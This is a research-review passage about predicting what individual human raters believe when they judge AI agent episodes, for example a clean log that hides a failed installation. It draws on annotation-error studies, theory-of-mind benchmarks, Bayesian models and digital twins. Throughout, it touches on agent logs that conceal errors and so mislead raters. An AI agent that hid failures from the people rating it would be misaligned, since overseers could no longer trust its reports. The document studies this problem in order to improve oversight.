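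In one example, annotators judged whether newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, when according to the text they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. Two of the four annotators answered that the text leaves this open because it gives only the low end, and all four later accepted their reasons. One answered "true", but in the second round everybody rejected the reason given, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth answered "false" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. Two of the others found that reasonable, but the fourth annotator no longer did, so the "false" label counts as an error.

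The annotators stood by 88.6% of their pairs. Of the 878 labels, counted once per item, 129 were errors. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per item, so a good deal of the disagreement was real.

The method depends on how willing people are to admit mistakes. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data with a statistical model that separates the effect of the item from the effect of the annotator. Whether annotators rejected their own labels depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. They estimated that an annotator whose tendency to reject their own labels was one standard deviation above typical would reject about 21% of them, while an annotator one standard deviation below would reject about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators. Still, a rater who never withdraws a label may be stubborn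 and not especially accurate.

Chew and colleagues also found that labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but that the raters who gave those departing labels had lower odds of later rejecting them. Raters who read an ambiguous text in an unusual way mostly kept to their reading, so a developer who treated every minority label as a mistake would "correct" many of them for no reason.

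VariErr's annotators could see the whole text from the start, so their mistakes came from reading or reasoning, and the second round added other people's arguments but no new facts. In a version for AI episodes, raters would need to judge each rater's account of what happened twice. Before the hidden part is revealed, they would judge whether the account is a reasonable reading of what they were shown, and afterward whether it is true. A reasonable but false account shows that the observation was misleading, which a developer would fix by showing more of the episode. An unreasonable account suggests that the rater was careless and needs training.

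### Scoring a prediction

Suppose raters have answered yes or no to "Do you think the installation worked?" Write $y_i = 1$ for a yes and $y_i = 0$ for a no, and $p_i$ for the predicted probability of a yes. The Brier score is the average squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Perfect predictions score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If raters gave percentages instead, those percentages replace $y_i$. Under the prize rule that Danz and colleagues tested, the chance of winning is 1 minus the same squared error.

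Raters aren't perfectly consistent, which limits how good any prediction can be. Suppose a rater would say yes to a certain log with probability $q$ each time. The expected squared error is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

If a rater answers yes with probability $q$, the best predicted probability is $p = q$, which has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$. Developers don't know $q$, but they can ask the same rater twice. If the two answers are independent, they differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, so half the rate of changed answers is the lowest expected Brier score any predictor can achieve. When raters give percentages, the lowest expected squared error is half the average squared difference between the two answers.

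This limit varies with how people arrived at their answers. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* (2023) showed people one item of a language task a second time. Among those who had reasoned their way to the correct answer, 11.4% switched, compared with 39.6% of those who had guessed. The formula gives best possible scores of about 0.06 for the reasoners and 0.20 for the guessers, so a model's score of 0.20 would be poor for the first group but the best possible for the second. Asking again too soon makes the limit look better than it is, because people remember and repeat their first answer.

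A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When it predicts an 80% chance of yes, the answer should be yes about 80% of the time. Good predictions must be calibrated, but a model can easily be calibrated without knowing anything about individual raters. If 60% of all answers are yes, a model that always predicts 60% is perfectly calibrated.

The correlation across raters on the same episode measures how well a model predicts differences in what those raters believed. It is calculated between the predictions for the raters and their answers, separately for each episode, and then averaged over episodes. If all the episodes were pooled first, a model could get a high correlation while making the same prediction for every rater of an episode, because nearly everyone recognizes an obvious crash or an obvious success.

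### Three baselines and ten raters

A score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the overall base rate, which ignores both the episode and the rater. A better baseline uses only the observation, so it gives the same prediction for every rater who saw it. The full prediction also uses what is known about the named rater, and only its gain over the observation-only baseline shows knowledge of that person.

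In an example with invented numbers, ten raters read the same clean log. Eight think the installation worked and two think it didn't. Across all earlier episodes, 60% of answers were yes. Two language models each predict every named rater's answer.

| Prediction | For the eight who said yes | For the two who said no | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% each | 60% each | 0.20 |
| Observation alone | 80% each | 80% each | 0.16 |
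| Named rater, model 1 | 95, 90, 90, 90, 85, 85, 80, 60% | 50, 40% | 0.07 |
| Named rater, model 2 | 95, 90, 85, 85, 80, 60, 50, 40% | 90, 90% | 0.25 |

When the ten raters answer again a week later, one changes their mind. The limit is half of that 10%, or 0.05, and model 1 is already close to it. Model 1 improves on the observation-only prediction by 0.09, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.86 with the answers.

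Model 2 makes the same ten predictions as Model 1 but assigns them to different people. Its average prediction is still 76.5%, close to the true share of 80%, so the two models look equally good by that measure. But Model 2's score is worse than the base rate's, and its correlation is −0.37. Using it to correct individual labels would do more harm than predicting 80% for everyone.

This comparison works only if the observation-only prediction is strong. If developers had used 60% for that prediction, a model that predicted 80% for all ten raters would have appeared to gain 0.04 from knowing the raters, when the gain came only from interpreting the log better. To make the test fair, developers can run the same language model with and without the information about the rater. The average answer of the other raters who saw the episode is a useful second check.

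Even a real gain may not need a language model. If the same two people doubt every clean log, developers could identify them from a spreadsheet of each rater's past answers. That is knowledge of the specific rater, but it takes almost no effort to get. Chance could also explain a correct prediction, since picking two of the ten raters at random would find both doubters one time in 45, and developers may try dozens of prompts. A serious test needs many episodes per rater, including some that are new to whoever wrote the prompt.

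The closest existing competition uses weaker baselines. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which used four datasets, including the first round of VariErr. In one task, teams predicted the distribution of labels for an item, and in the other they predicted the label a particular annotator gave. The official baselines were random answers and the most frequent answer in the training data, which the organizers kept simple to avoid discouraging teams. A system could beat both on the second task by understanding the items well, without knowing anything about the annotators, so beating them is little evidence that a system can tell one annotator from another.

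### What has been tested directly

A brief search found no experiment that records raters' beliefs about AI episodes and then tests a language model's predictions of those beliefs. One may exist, but for now the evidence that such predictions work is indirect.

Each of the closest studies lacks something essential. The priming study by Dandekar and colleagues compared labels and did not use a language model to make predictions. In the contest that Leonardelli and colleagues ran, teams predicted the labels named people gave, not what those people believed.

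Weber-Genzel and colleagues came closer when they had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rank the 878 labels by how likely they were to be mistakes. The annotators themselves later rejected 46 of its top 100. Ranking by the other annotators' votes found 47, and a random selection of 100 would include about 15. This is good evidence that even a model from 2023 could recognize many mistakes that people would later admit. But GPT-4 was given the annotators' written reasons, which developers usually don't have for preference data, and it judged whether a reason made sense rather than predicting what a given person had thought.

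A direct test would not take very much rater time. VariErr's four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 164 hours in total for 500 items. Reading a log takes longer than reading two sentences, and testing predictions about individuals would need more than four people. But 20 raters who each spent a working day on the same 40 episodes would produce 800 stated beliefs, enough for a first comparison of a language model's predictions with all three baselines.

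## Inferring a belief from what the rater could see

A rater's belief about an episode depends partly on the rater and partly on what was on the screen. For example, most people who read an installation log with no errors will conclude that the installation worked. A language model that can predict this shared conclusion would supply the observation-only baseline from the ten-rater example.

Inferring a rater's belief relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or knows. Researchers have tested this ability in language models with stories, games and reading exercises. None of these tests involves people rating AI episodes, but some are similar.

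### The false-belief test

Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Someone who answers "the box" reports where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand other people's beliefs.

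A rater who reads a clean log after a silent failure is in Sally's position. The error happened out of sight, so the rater still thinks the installation worked. A language model that has read the full record knows about the error and has to set that knowledge aside to predict the rater's belief. If it predicts that the rater suspects a failure, it makes the same mistake as the child who points to the box.

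*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the dispute that followed the first results for language models. For Michal Kosinski's study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old does. James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a large set of established tests, and it matched people on false beliefs and did better than they did on irony. Critics objected that those tests were probably in its training data.

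Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief tasks so that the person in the story no longer had a false belief. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person expected chocolate. Pi and colleagues later traced many of these errors to a failure to infer a physical fact, that people can see through a transparent bag. When they stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. A developer predicting a rater's belief could likewise state in the prompt which panels of the interface were open and which lines were visible without scrolling.

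Models of that period still fail when the stories are made hard enough. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites an experiment in which a program searched for difficult combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving things. On those stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%.

### Keeping track of who knows what

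A single right answer shows little about how a model arrived at it, so Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, asked models to write out the beliefs of characters in short stories. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 beliefs. In the first stage, a model reads a story and lists what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In the second, it receives a finished list and labels each belief in seven ways, such as whether it is true and whether one character, several or everyone has access to the information.

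Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at listing beliefs, scoring 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and invented beliefs. The best of the ten models got 86% of the labels right overall, but the models did much worse at labeling who has access to the information, scoring between 56% and 75%. They were also better at listing the facts of a story than at listing what a particular character believed about those facts. Sometimes a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent.

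The absolute scores deserve little weight. The reference lists were written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 73 against human-written lists for 21 stories. GPT-5 judged whether a model's wording matched the reference, and scores rose by 14 to 19 points when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced it with Llama-3.3 70B. Comparing the two kinds of test is more informative. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering ordinary questions about the same stories, so a good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

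Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, suspected that models lose track mostly because of poor bookkeeping. They had a language model translate each story into a list of simple actions, such as "move", "open" and "tell". An ordinary program then carried out the actions one at a time and recorded where everything was and who had seen or heard what. Given that record, the language model answered the question.

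With the record, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88% on a benchmark about people searching for things at home, where humans score 83%. On a second benchmark, with several people who act and talk, it rose from 42% to 89%, against 94% for humans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by a similar amount on the first and by 30 points on the second. Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test reading and state tracking. Some reasoning errors remained, though. In 27 of the 40 wrong answers they inspected by hand, the record was correct but the model drew a faulty inference from it.

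This is fairly good news for belief prediction, because the rating interface determines what a rater saw, and developers can store that instead of reconstructing it from a story. They can then mostly look up who had access to which information, and working this out was the weakest skill in OmniToM. They can also leave everything the rater did not see out of the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to ignore an error that was hidden from the rater.

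Sahin and colleagues studied how two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, solve the simple version of the test. They used pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice saw a food truck drive away. They copied the output of a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) from one story into the other and measured how far the model's answer shifted. In Qwen, one group of heads in the middle layers responded to whether Alice's belief was out of date. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the old or the new location.

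Largely the same middle-layer heads affected the answer whether the question was about a belief, a photograph taken before the truck moved, or a copied variable in a Python program. The effects across heads correlated at 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks and at 0.90 between the belief and code tasks. Adding the photograph task's signal for "out of date" to the belief task shifted the answer slightly more than the belief task's own signal did. The models seem to use a general method for comparing a stored record with the present state of the world.

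A method like that may be good enough for a rater who missed something, since a log that omits an error is like an outdated photograph. But the method yields what the log shows, and a rater can read the log and believe something else. Sahin and colleagues tested only three simple story templates and leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

### Stating a belief and using it

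SimpleToM, by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), is the benchmark closest to the case of a rater who missed an error. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one story, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must then say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The first question is about Mary's belief, and the other two require the model to use that belief without being prompted to.

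| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Random guessing would give 50% in every column, so several models did far worse than chance on the last question. They judged Mary as if she had known about the mold. In one transcript that shows how this happens, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, reasoned that since the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, the neighbor's main concern would be safety. It predicted that the neighbor would call animal control instead of offering to help carry the box.

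The models stated the right belief but failed to use it in later answers until the prompt reminded them of it. When Gu and colleagues put the first question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking the second or third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on behavior and from 25% to 84% on judgment. GPT-4o reached 83% on behavior but only 42% on judgment.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same gap in three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognized beliefs 99% of the time but predicted the resulting behavior only 29% of the time, or 63% with a reminder. When they instead gave it one answered question from the same family of stories, its accuracy rose to 66% on behavior but fell from 26% to 14% on judgment. Gu and colleagues had measured 55% on judgment for the same model without help.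 The two teams scored answers differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The discrepancy is a reason not to read much into a gap of ten or twenty points on tests like these.

The newest general-purpose models in these studies are GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested both on nine theory-of-mind benchmarks and let them answer only with the label of an option. On a subset of SimpleToM, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 50% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67%, with the three kinds of question pooled. Pooled scores don't show how large the gap is, but a model without it would have scored close to 100%. So the gap remained under those conditions, although either model might do better if it could reason before answering.

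It is unclear whether reasoning helps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models. Those trained to reason at length did better on one benchmark, worse on another and had mixed results on a third. On the hardest benchmark, which asks about beliefs nested up to four deep, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on the same benchmark were mostly in very long responses, of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

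Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that long reasoning harms performance on theory-of-mind tasks, but some of those long failures may be answers cut off by their output limit. Wherever they could, they limited output to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. The limit could also explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48% to 71% when they stopped its reasoning early and forced it to answer. In any case, beliefs nested four deep have little to do with raters. On SimpleToM, whose stories are closer to the rater's situation, increasing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 raised its behavior score only from 59% to 60%.

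To correct labels, the proposal needs an answer to the first SimpleToM question, which models get right. Once a model has inferred the rater's belief, the choice formula converts it into a predicted label, so the model doesn't have to apply the belief itself. Two other shortcuts look much riskier. One is to ask a model directly which episode the rater will prefer, which is a behavior question. The other is to ask whether a label was reasonable, in order to throw out bad labels. This is a judgment question, and the model may classify a label as unreasonable because the rater ignored an error they were never shown.

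However, the scores of 95% and above on the first question are weaker evidence than they look. The main character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the hidden fact, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, got 92% on this question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B got 62%. The smaller model's score looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than an understanding of what Mary knows. A convincing test would include stories where the character can see the problem, as in Ullman's transparent bag. For raters, the test would use pairs of episodes that differ in whether the log includes the error. A useful predictor should expect most raters to notice the error only when it is in the log.

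### Games against people

Another weakness of stories is that the model only comments on a situation somebody else wrote. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had language models and 251 people play two games that reward predicting an opponent. In the first, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players in this game. It did better than them in the second, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

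In the first game, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned far less than people when they simply chose a move. All three earned more when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice first, and GPT-4.1 then matched people. The reminder in SimpleToM had a similar effect. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance. Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, even though its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Telling a model to predict its opponent can therefore improve its results even when its predictions are poor. Developers who judge a belief predictor only by whether it improves the final reward could mistake a poor predictor for a good one.

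### Bayesian theory of mind

One can calculate what a reasonable person would conclude instead of asking a language model for a belief. Bayesian theory of mind does this by assuming that a person starts with expectations, updates them based on what they see, and acts on the result.

For the rater with the clean log, the first step is to list the possible worlds, meaning the ways things could have gone. The installation worked, or it failed and printed an error, or it failed with the error hidden. The second step is to give each world a prior, which is its probability before the rater has seen anything. If the rater expects 70% of installations to work and one failure in ten to leave no trace, the priors are 70%, 27% and 3%.

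The third step is to ask how likely each world was to produce what the person saw. A success always gives a clean log in this example, and so does a hidden failure, while a visible failure never does. The final step is to multiply each prior by that likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$B(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,P(s')}.$$

Here $s$ is a possible world, $o$ is what the person saw, and $B$ is the belief from the choice model of Lang and colleagues. The log rules out a visible failure, so the belief that the installation worked is 0.70 / 0.73, or about 96%. A rater who thinks that half of all failures leave no trace would start with 70% for success and 15% for each kind of failure, and would end up at about 82%. Both raters reasoned correctly from the same log, and their beliefs differ only because they expected different things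 of the system beforehand.

An onlooker usually doesn't know those expectations and has to infer them from what the person does. Write $b_0$ for the person's initial belief, $b_t$ for the belief after they have updated it up to step $t$, $g$ for their goal and $a_t$ for their action at that step. In simplified form, the onlooker calculates

$$P(b_0, g \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \propto P(b_0, g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_t, g).$$

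Each action makes the beliefs and goals that would explain it more probable. Suppose someone needs a key and walks away from box 3. They would do that 20% of the time if they thought the key was probably in box 3, and 70% of the time if they thought it was probably elsewhere. An onlooker who initially found the two beliefs equally likely should give the second a probability of 78%. If the person later turns round and heads for box 3, that probability should fall.

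Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested such a model in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, using people's judgments about a cartoon player who searches a maze for keys hidden in boxes. Participants watched the player move and rated sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty" on a scale from 1 to 7. A small language model translated each sentence into a formula, and the Bayesian model calculated how probable the formula was, given the player's movements. In these formulas, "believes" requires the player to be at least 75% sure, "must" at least 95%, and "might" at least 20%.

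The Bayesian model's scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.76. GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its best prompt, which included a picture, a written account of the player's moves and human ratings of four other sentences about the same maze. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.23. A version of the Bayesian model that assumed the player already knew where all the keys were reached only 0.10, so the original model's fit depended almost entirely on allowing for the player's incomplete knowledge.

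Ying and colleagues chose the probabilities for "believes", "might" and the other verbs to maximize the match with these same ratings, which explains some of the Bayesian model's lead, although they report that the result holds when they vary the settings. Both language models are from 2024, and newer results on other tests give no reason to assume that current models would do as badly here. The correlation measures agreement with other onlookers, because the player was an animation and had no beliefs to ask about. A predictor of raters' beliefs has to match what the raters themselves report instead.

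The method is also hard to scale. The mazes had two or three boxes, and the program checked every combination of starting belief, goal and hidden state. A long agent log has far too many possible histories to check them all, so the calculation would have to cover only a few features, as in Lang and Forré's version of the belief model. Developers would still need priors, which they could get by asking raters how often they expect such a system to fail. A language model could then estimate how likely each outcome was to produce a log like the one on the screen. If a prediction was wrong, developers could see which assumption produced it.

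### When the model knows more than the reader

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and they assume others know it too. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. A language model made this error in the example of the snake in the toolbox, and so, in a way, did the Bayesian model that assumed a fully informed player. Removing hidden steps from the prompt prevents the most obvious version of the error, but a subtler one remains possible when the model interprets what the rater saw better than the rater did.

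Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) measured how large that difference can be in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, a study of how much people learn from science news. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates answered six questions on each of 30 research topics. They then read a news article, an abstract or a tweet about the topic and answered the same questions again without looking back. Every question had an "I do not know" option. The researchers tried to reproduce the students' answers with GPT-4o-mini, adding one feature at a time.

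| Who answered | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model, answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| With student personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| With restricted memory as well | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| With an explicit option not to know | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| With answers drawn from stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
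| Full simulator | 39.1% | 30.5% | 30.4% |

These totals appear to pool answers from before and after reading. Without a persona, the model answered nine in ten questions correctly and never responded that it did not know. The personas were instructions to behave like particular kinds of student, such as one with low confidence who skims and does not check details, and they had almost no effect. A model instructed to play a student who forgets numbers still chose the right number when it could work it out.

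Limiting the model's information and letting it express uncertainty helped. To restrict its memory, the model first wrote a short note of what a reader would remember, then answered from the note without the article. The next version allowed "I don't know" as an answer. In the last steps, the model gave a probability for every option, and a program drew one answer at random according to those probabilities.

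The fourth version of the simulator, which had the option not to know, was wrong on only 8.5% of answers, while the students were wrong on 40.7%. When the model lacked information it mostly chose that option, whereas the students often settled on something false. This difference matters particularly for raters, because a rater who has been fooled also believes something false. If a simulator turns every gap in knowledge into "not sure", it will predict doubt in the cases where a developer needs it to predict a confident mistake.

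The last two versions come closer to the students' overall share of wrong answers. This was to be expected, because Soós and colleagues built the personas from the same students' response patterns and tuned the simulator to reproduce their answers. On a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, where 0 means identical, the version that drew its answers from stated probabilities scored 0.02 for the totals and 1.93 for individual questions. The simulator can therefore produce the right number of wrong answers but on the wrong questions. The measure also treats all wrong answers as the same, so a simulated student would match a real student who made a different mistake. The researchers recommend the simulator for screening articles, not as a replacement for human readers.

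GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. A stronger one would follow role-play instructions more closely, but it would also have more knowledge to leave out of its answers. With agent logs, that knowledge could be quite specific. Suppose a command in the log ends with `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages. A capable model will recognize that the clean output may be hiding errors. Many raters won't know what those characters mean, and some who do will overlook them.

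The memory step suggests one remedy. A model could first write down what a hurried reader would remember of the log, and a second call could then answer from that note alone. Only a comparison with raters' own answers could show whether the note omits what raters actually overlook.

### From story characters to raters

In a false-belief story, the character either saw the marble move or didn't, and that determines what the character believes. Test makers take care to keep the answer clear. For SimpleToM, language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 in which all three raters accepted every part, including what the character would know and do next. This filter is sensible for a benchmark that needs an answer key, but it also removes the stories people disagreed about, which may be the ones most like an ambiguous log.

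A rater can have something on the screen without taking it in, a possibility the stories leave out. Sally sees everything that happens while she is in the room, but a rater with a log of several hundred lines may have had the error in view and skipped it, or read "0 packages failed" as "packages failed". Even VariErr's annotators, who had only short texts to read, made mistakes that they later admitted. In story tests, a record of what was visible is enough to track much of what a character believes, but a record of what the interface displayed doesn't show what a rater skipped or misread.

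Developers could infer a rater's beliefs somewhat more accurately by recording more than the display. Scrolling, time spent on each part of the log and clicks on collapsed sections are evidence of what the rater could have noticed, and a Bayesian model can treat them as actions that reveal a belief. This evidence is inconclusive, since people can look at a line for ten seconds and still misunderstand it.

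A predictor that has learned to give the one correct belief will also be overconfident. In the ten-rater example, the correct answer for the clean log on a story test would be "the rater thinks it worked", but two of the ten raters doubted that it had. A model that gave this answer a probability of 100% for every rater would have a Brier score of 0.20, no better than predicting the overall base rate without reading the log.

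## Predicting one particular rater

In the ten-rater example, eight people thought the installation had worked and two doubted it. A language model given only the log might correctly estimate that 80% of raters will think the installation worked, but it can't predict which raters won't without information about them.

Developers could give a language model demographic facts like the rater's age and education, a long profile from questionnaires or interviews, or a record of the rater's earlier labels, perhaps with written reasons. Researchers have tested all three for predicting people's survey answers and labels, but very few have tried to predict a particular person's beliefs.

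### Digital twins

A persona prompt instructs a language model to answer as a described person would, such as a 45-year-old nurse with two children. For a digital twin, the model instead gets extensive data about one real person. If a few hours of questions were enough to build a good twin of each rater, developers could ask the twin about every log instead of asking the rater.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea so far. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. To make a twin, they put all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation,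 and asked each twin the same questions as its human counterpart. The studies had 1,784 human participants and 164 outcomes in total.

Peng and colleagues scored the twins in two ways. The first score, accuracy, is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The second score is the correlation between people's answers and their twins', calculated across people for each outcome and then averaged over outcomes.

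| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers get. The same model with no personal information already achieves 0.105 of that gain. Fourteen demographic facts add 0.012, and the hundreds of other answers add 0.002, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

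Accuracy is high because people give similar answers to most questions, so a sensible guess about the typical person is usually close. A predictor that outputs "thinks it worked" for all ten raters of the clean log would have an accuracy of 0.80 on this measure, higher than the twins' accuracy, but would miss both raters who doubted it.

The correlation is a fairer test of knowledge about individuals, and 0.197 is low, meaning that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variance between people. If predicted beliefs about the clean log had the same correlation with the ten raters' answers, their Brier score would be about 0.154 even after the best possible rescaling, only slightly better than the 0.160 from predicting 80% for everyone. The good model in that example scored 0.07.

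The profile raises the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 but leaves accuracy unchanged. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both people, while twins with full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point, but only the full profiles put the two people in the right order. On the actual outcome behind this example, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

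Getting predictions in the right order is useful for correcting labels, because developers who have asked a few raters directly can subtract a constant error. A correlation of 0.555 would be useful for this. Correlations tended to be higher for personality, social cognition and how people deal with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where different participants saw different versions. The lower correlations for questions with different versions are a concern because raters usually see different episodes.

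The highest correlation Peng and colleagues got from any twin setup was 0.232, using the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data did no better. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and may do better. But a 13,000-character summary worked about as well as the full 128,000 characters, so the tested models seem to have gained little from the extra detail.

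### How the twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues also found five patterns in the errors. The most basic is that twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from its human's answer but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gives with no personal information. The profile usually moves the model's answer in the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

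When the twins' answers do shift, it is toward a demographic stereotype. A model given 279 of a person's answers to personality questions still answers much as it would for anyone of the same age, sex, income and party. The gap between full-profile twins and twins given only demographics was just 0.132.

Twins were also more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, and for people with moderate politics or moderate religious attendance. If developers used such predictions to correct preference data, the corrections would be worst for raters whom the training text represents poorly, and developers would not see this in the average accuracy.

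The other two distortions affect the content of the answers, and both matter for beliefs about AI systems. Twins tended to view technology more favorably than their humans did. For instance, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also viewed people in general more kindly. A twin that favors technology in this way would probably overestimate how much a rater trusts a clean log.

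Twins were also too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer questions with a correct answer perfectly, another case of the curse of knowledge, even when the model was given hundreds of answers about the person, including results from cognitive tests. They also failed to reproduce several well-known biases unless the experiment was famous. They showed a strong tendency to stick with a default option in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new design, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data. A developer who checks a belief predictor on textbook cases of people being fooled could be falsely reassured in the same way.

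### Why earlier twins seemed better

Two earlier projects reported much higher figures. In one, researchers interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and built twins from the transcripts. Those twins reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Twin-2K-500 reported 88% for its twins on questions it had held back.

Both are relative accuracies: the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when they retake the survey. The Twin-2K-500 twins had a plain accuracy of 72%, so the 88% implies that people matched their own answers about 82% of the time. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since no predictor can be expected to beat it by much, but it raises every predictor's score, including those of useless ones. If we assume people in the 19 new studies were also 82% consistent, the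 relative accuracy would be 91% for the full-profile twins, 90% for GPT-4.1 with no information about the person, and 77% for random answers.

The interview study also reported a much higher correlation than 0.197. Peng and colleagues point out that it was calculated across questions for each person, whereas theirs was calculated across people for each question. Correlating across questions inflates the figure, as pooling episodes does for raters, because a twin that rates murder as worse than littering, as almost everyone does, will correlate well with any given person over a list of crimes.

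The earlier tests may have been easier in other ways too. Both used well-known surveys and experiments that could have been in the models' training data. The interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

### Follow-ups with newer models

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six other models on Twin-2K-500, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy over 17 tasks ranged from 68% to 72%, so none of the models clearly beat the original twins. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions for the same person were medium to large, as expected from the difference between the two measures.

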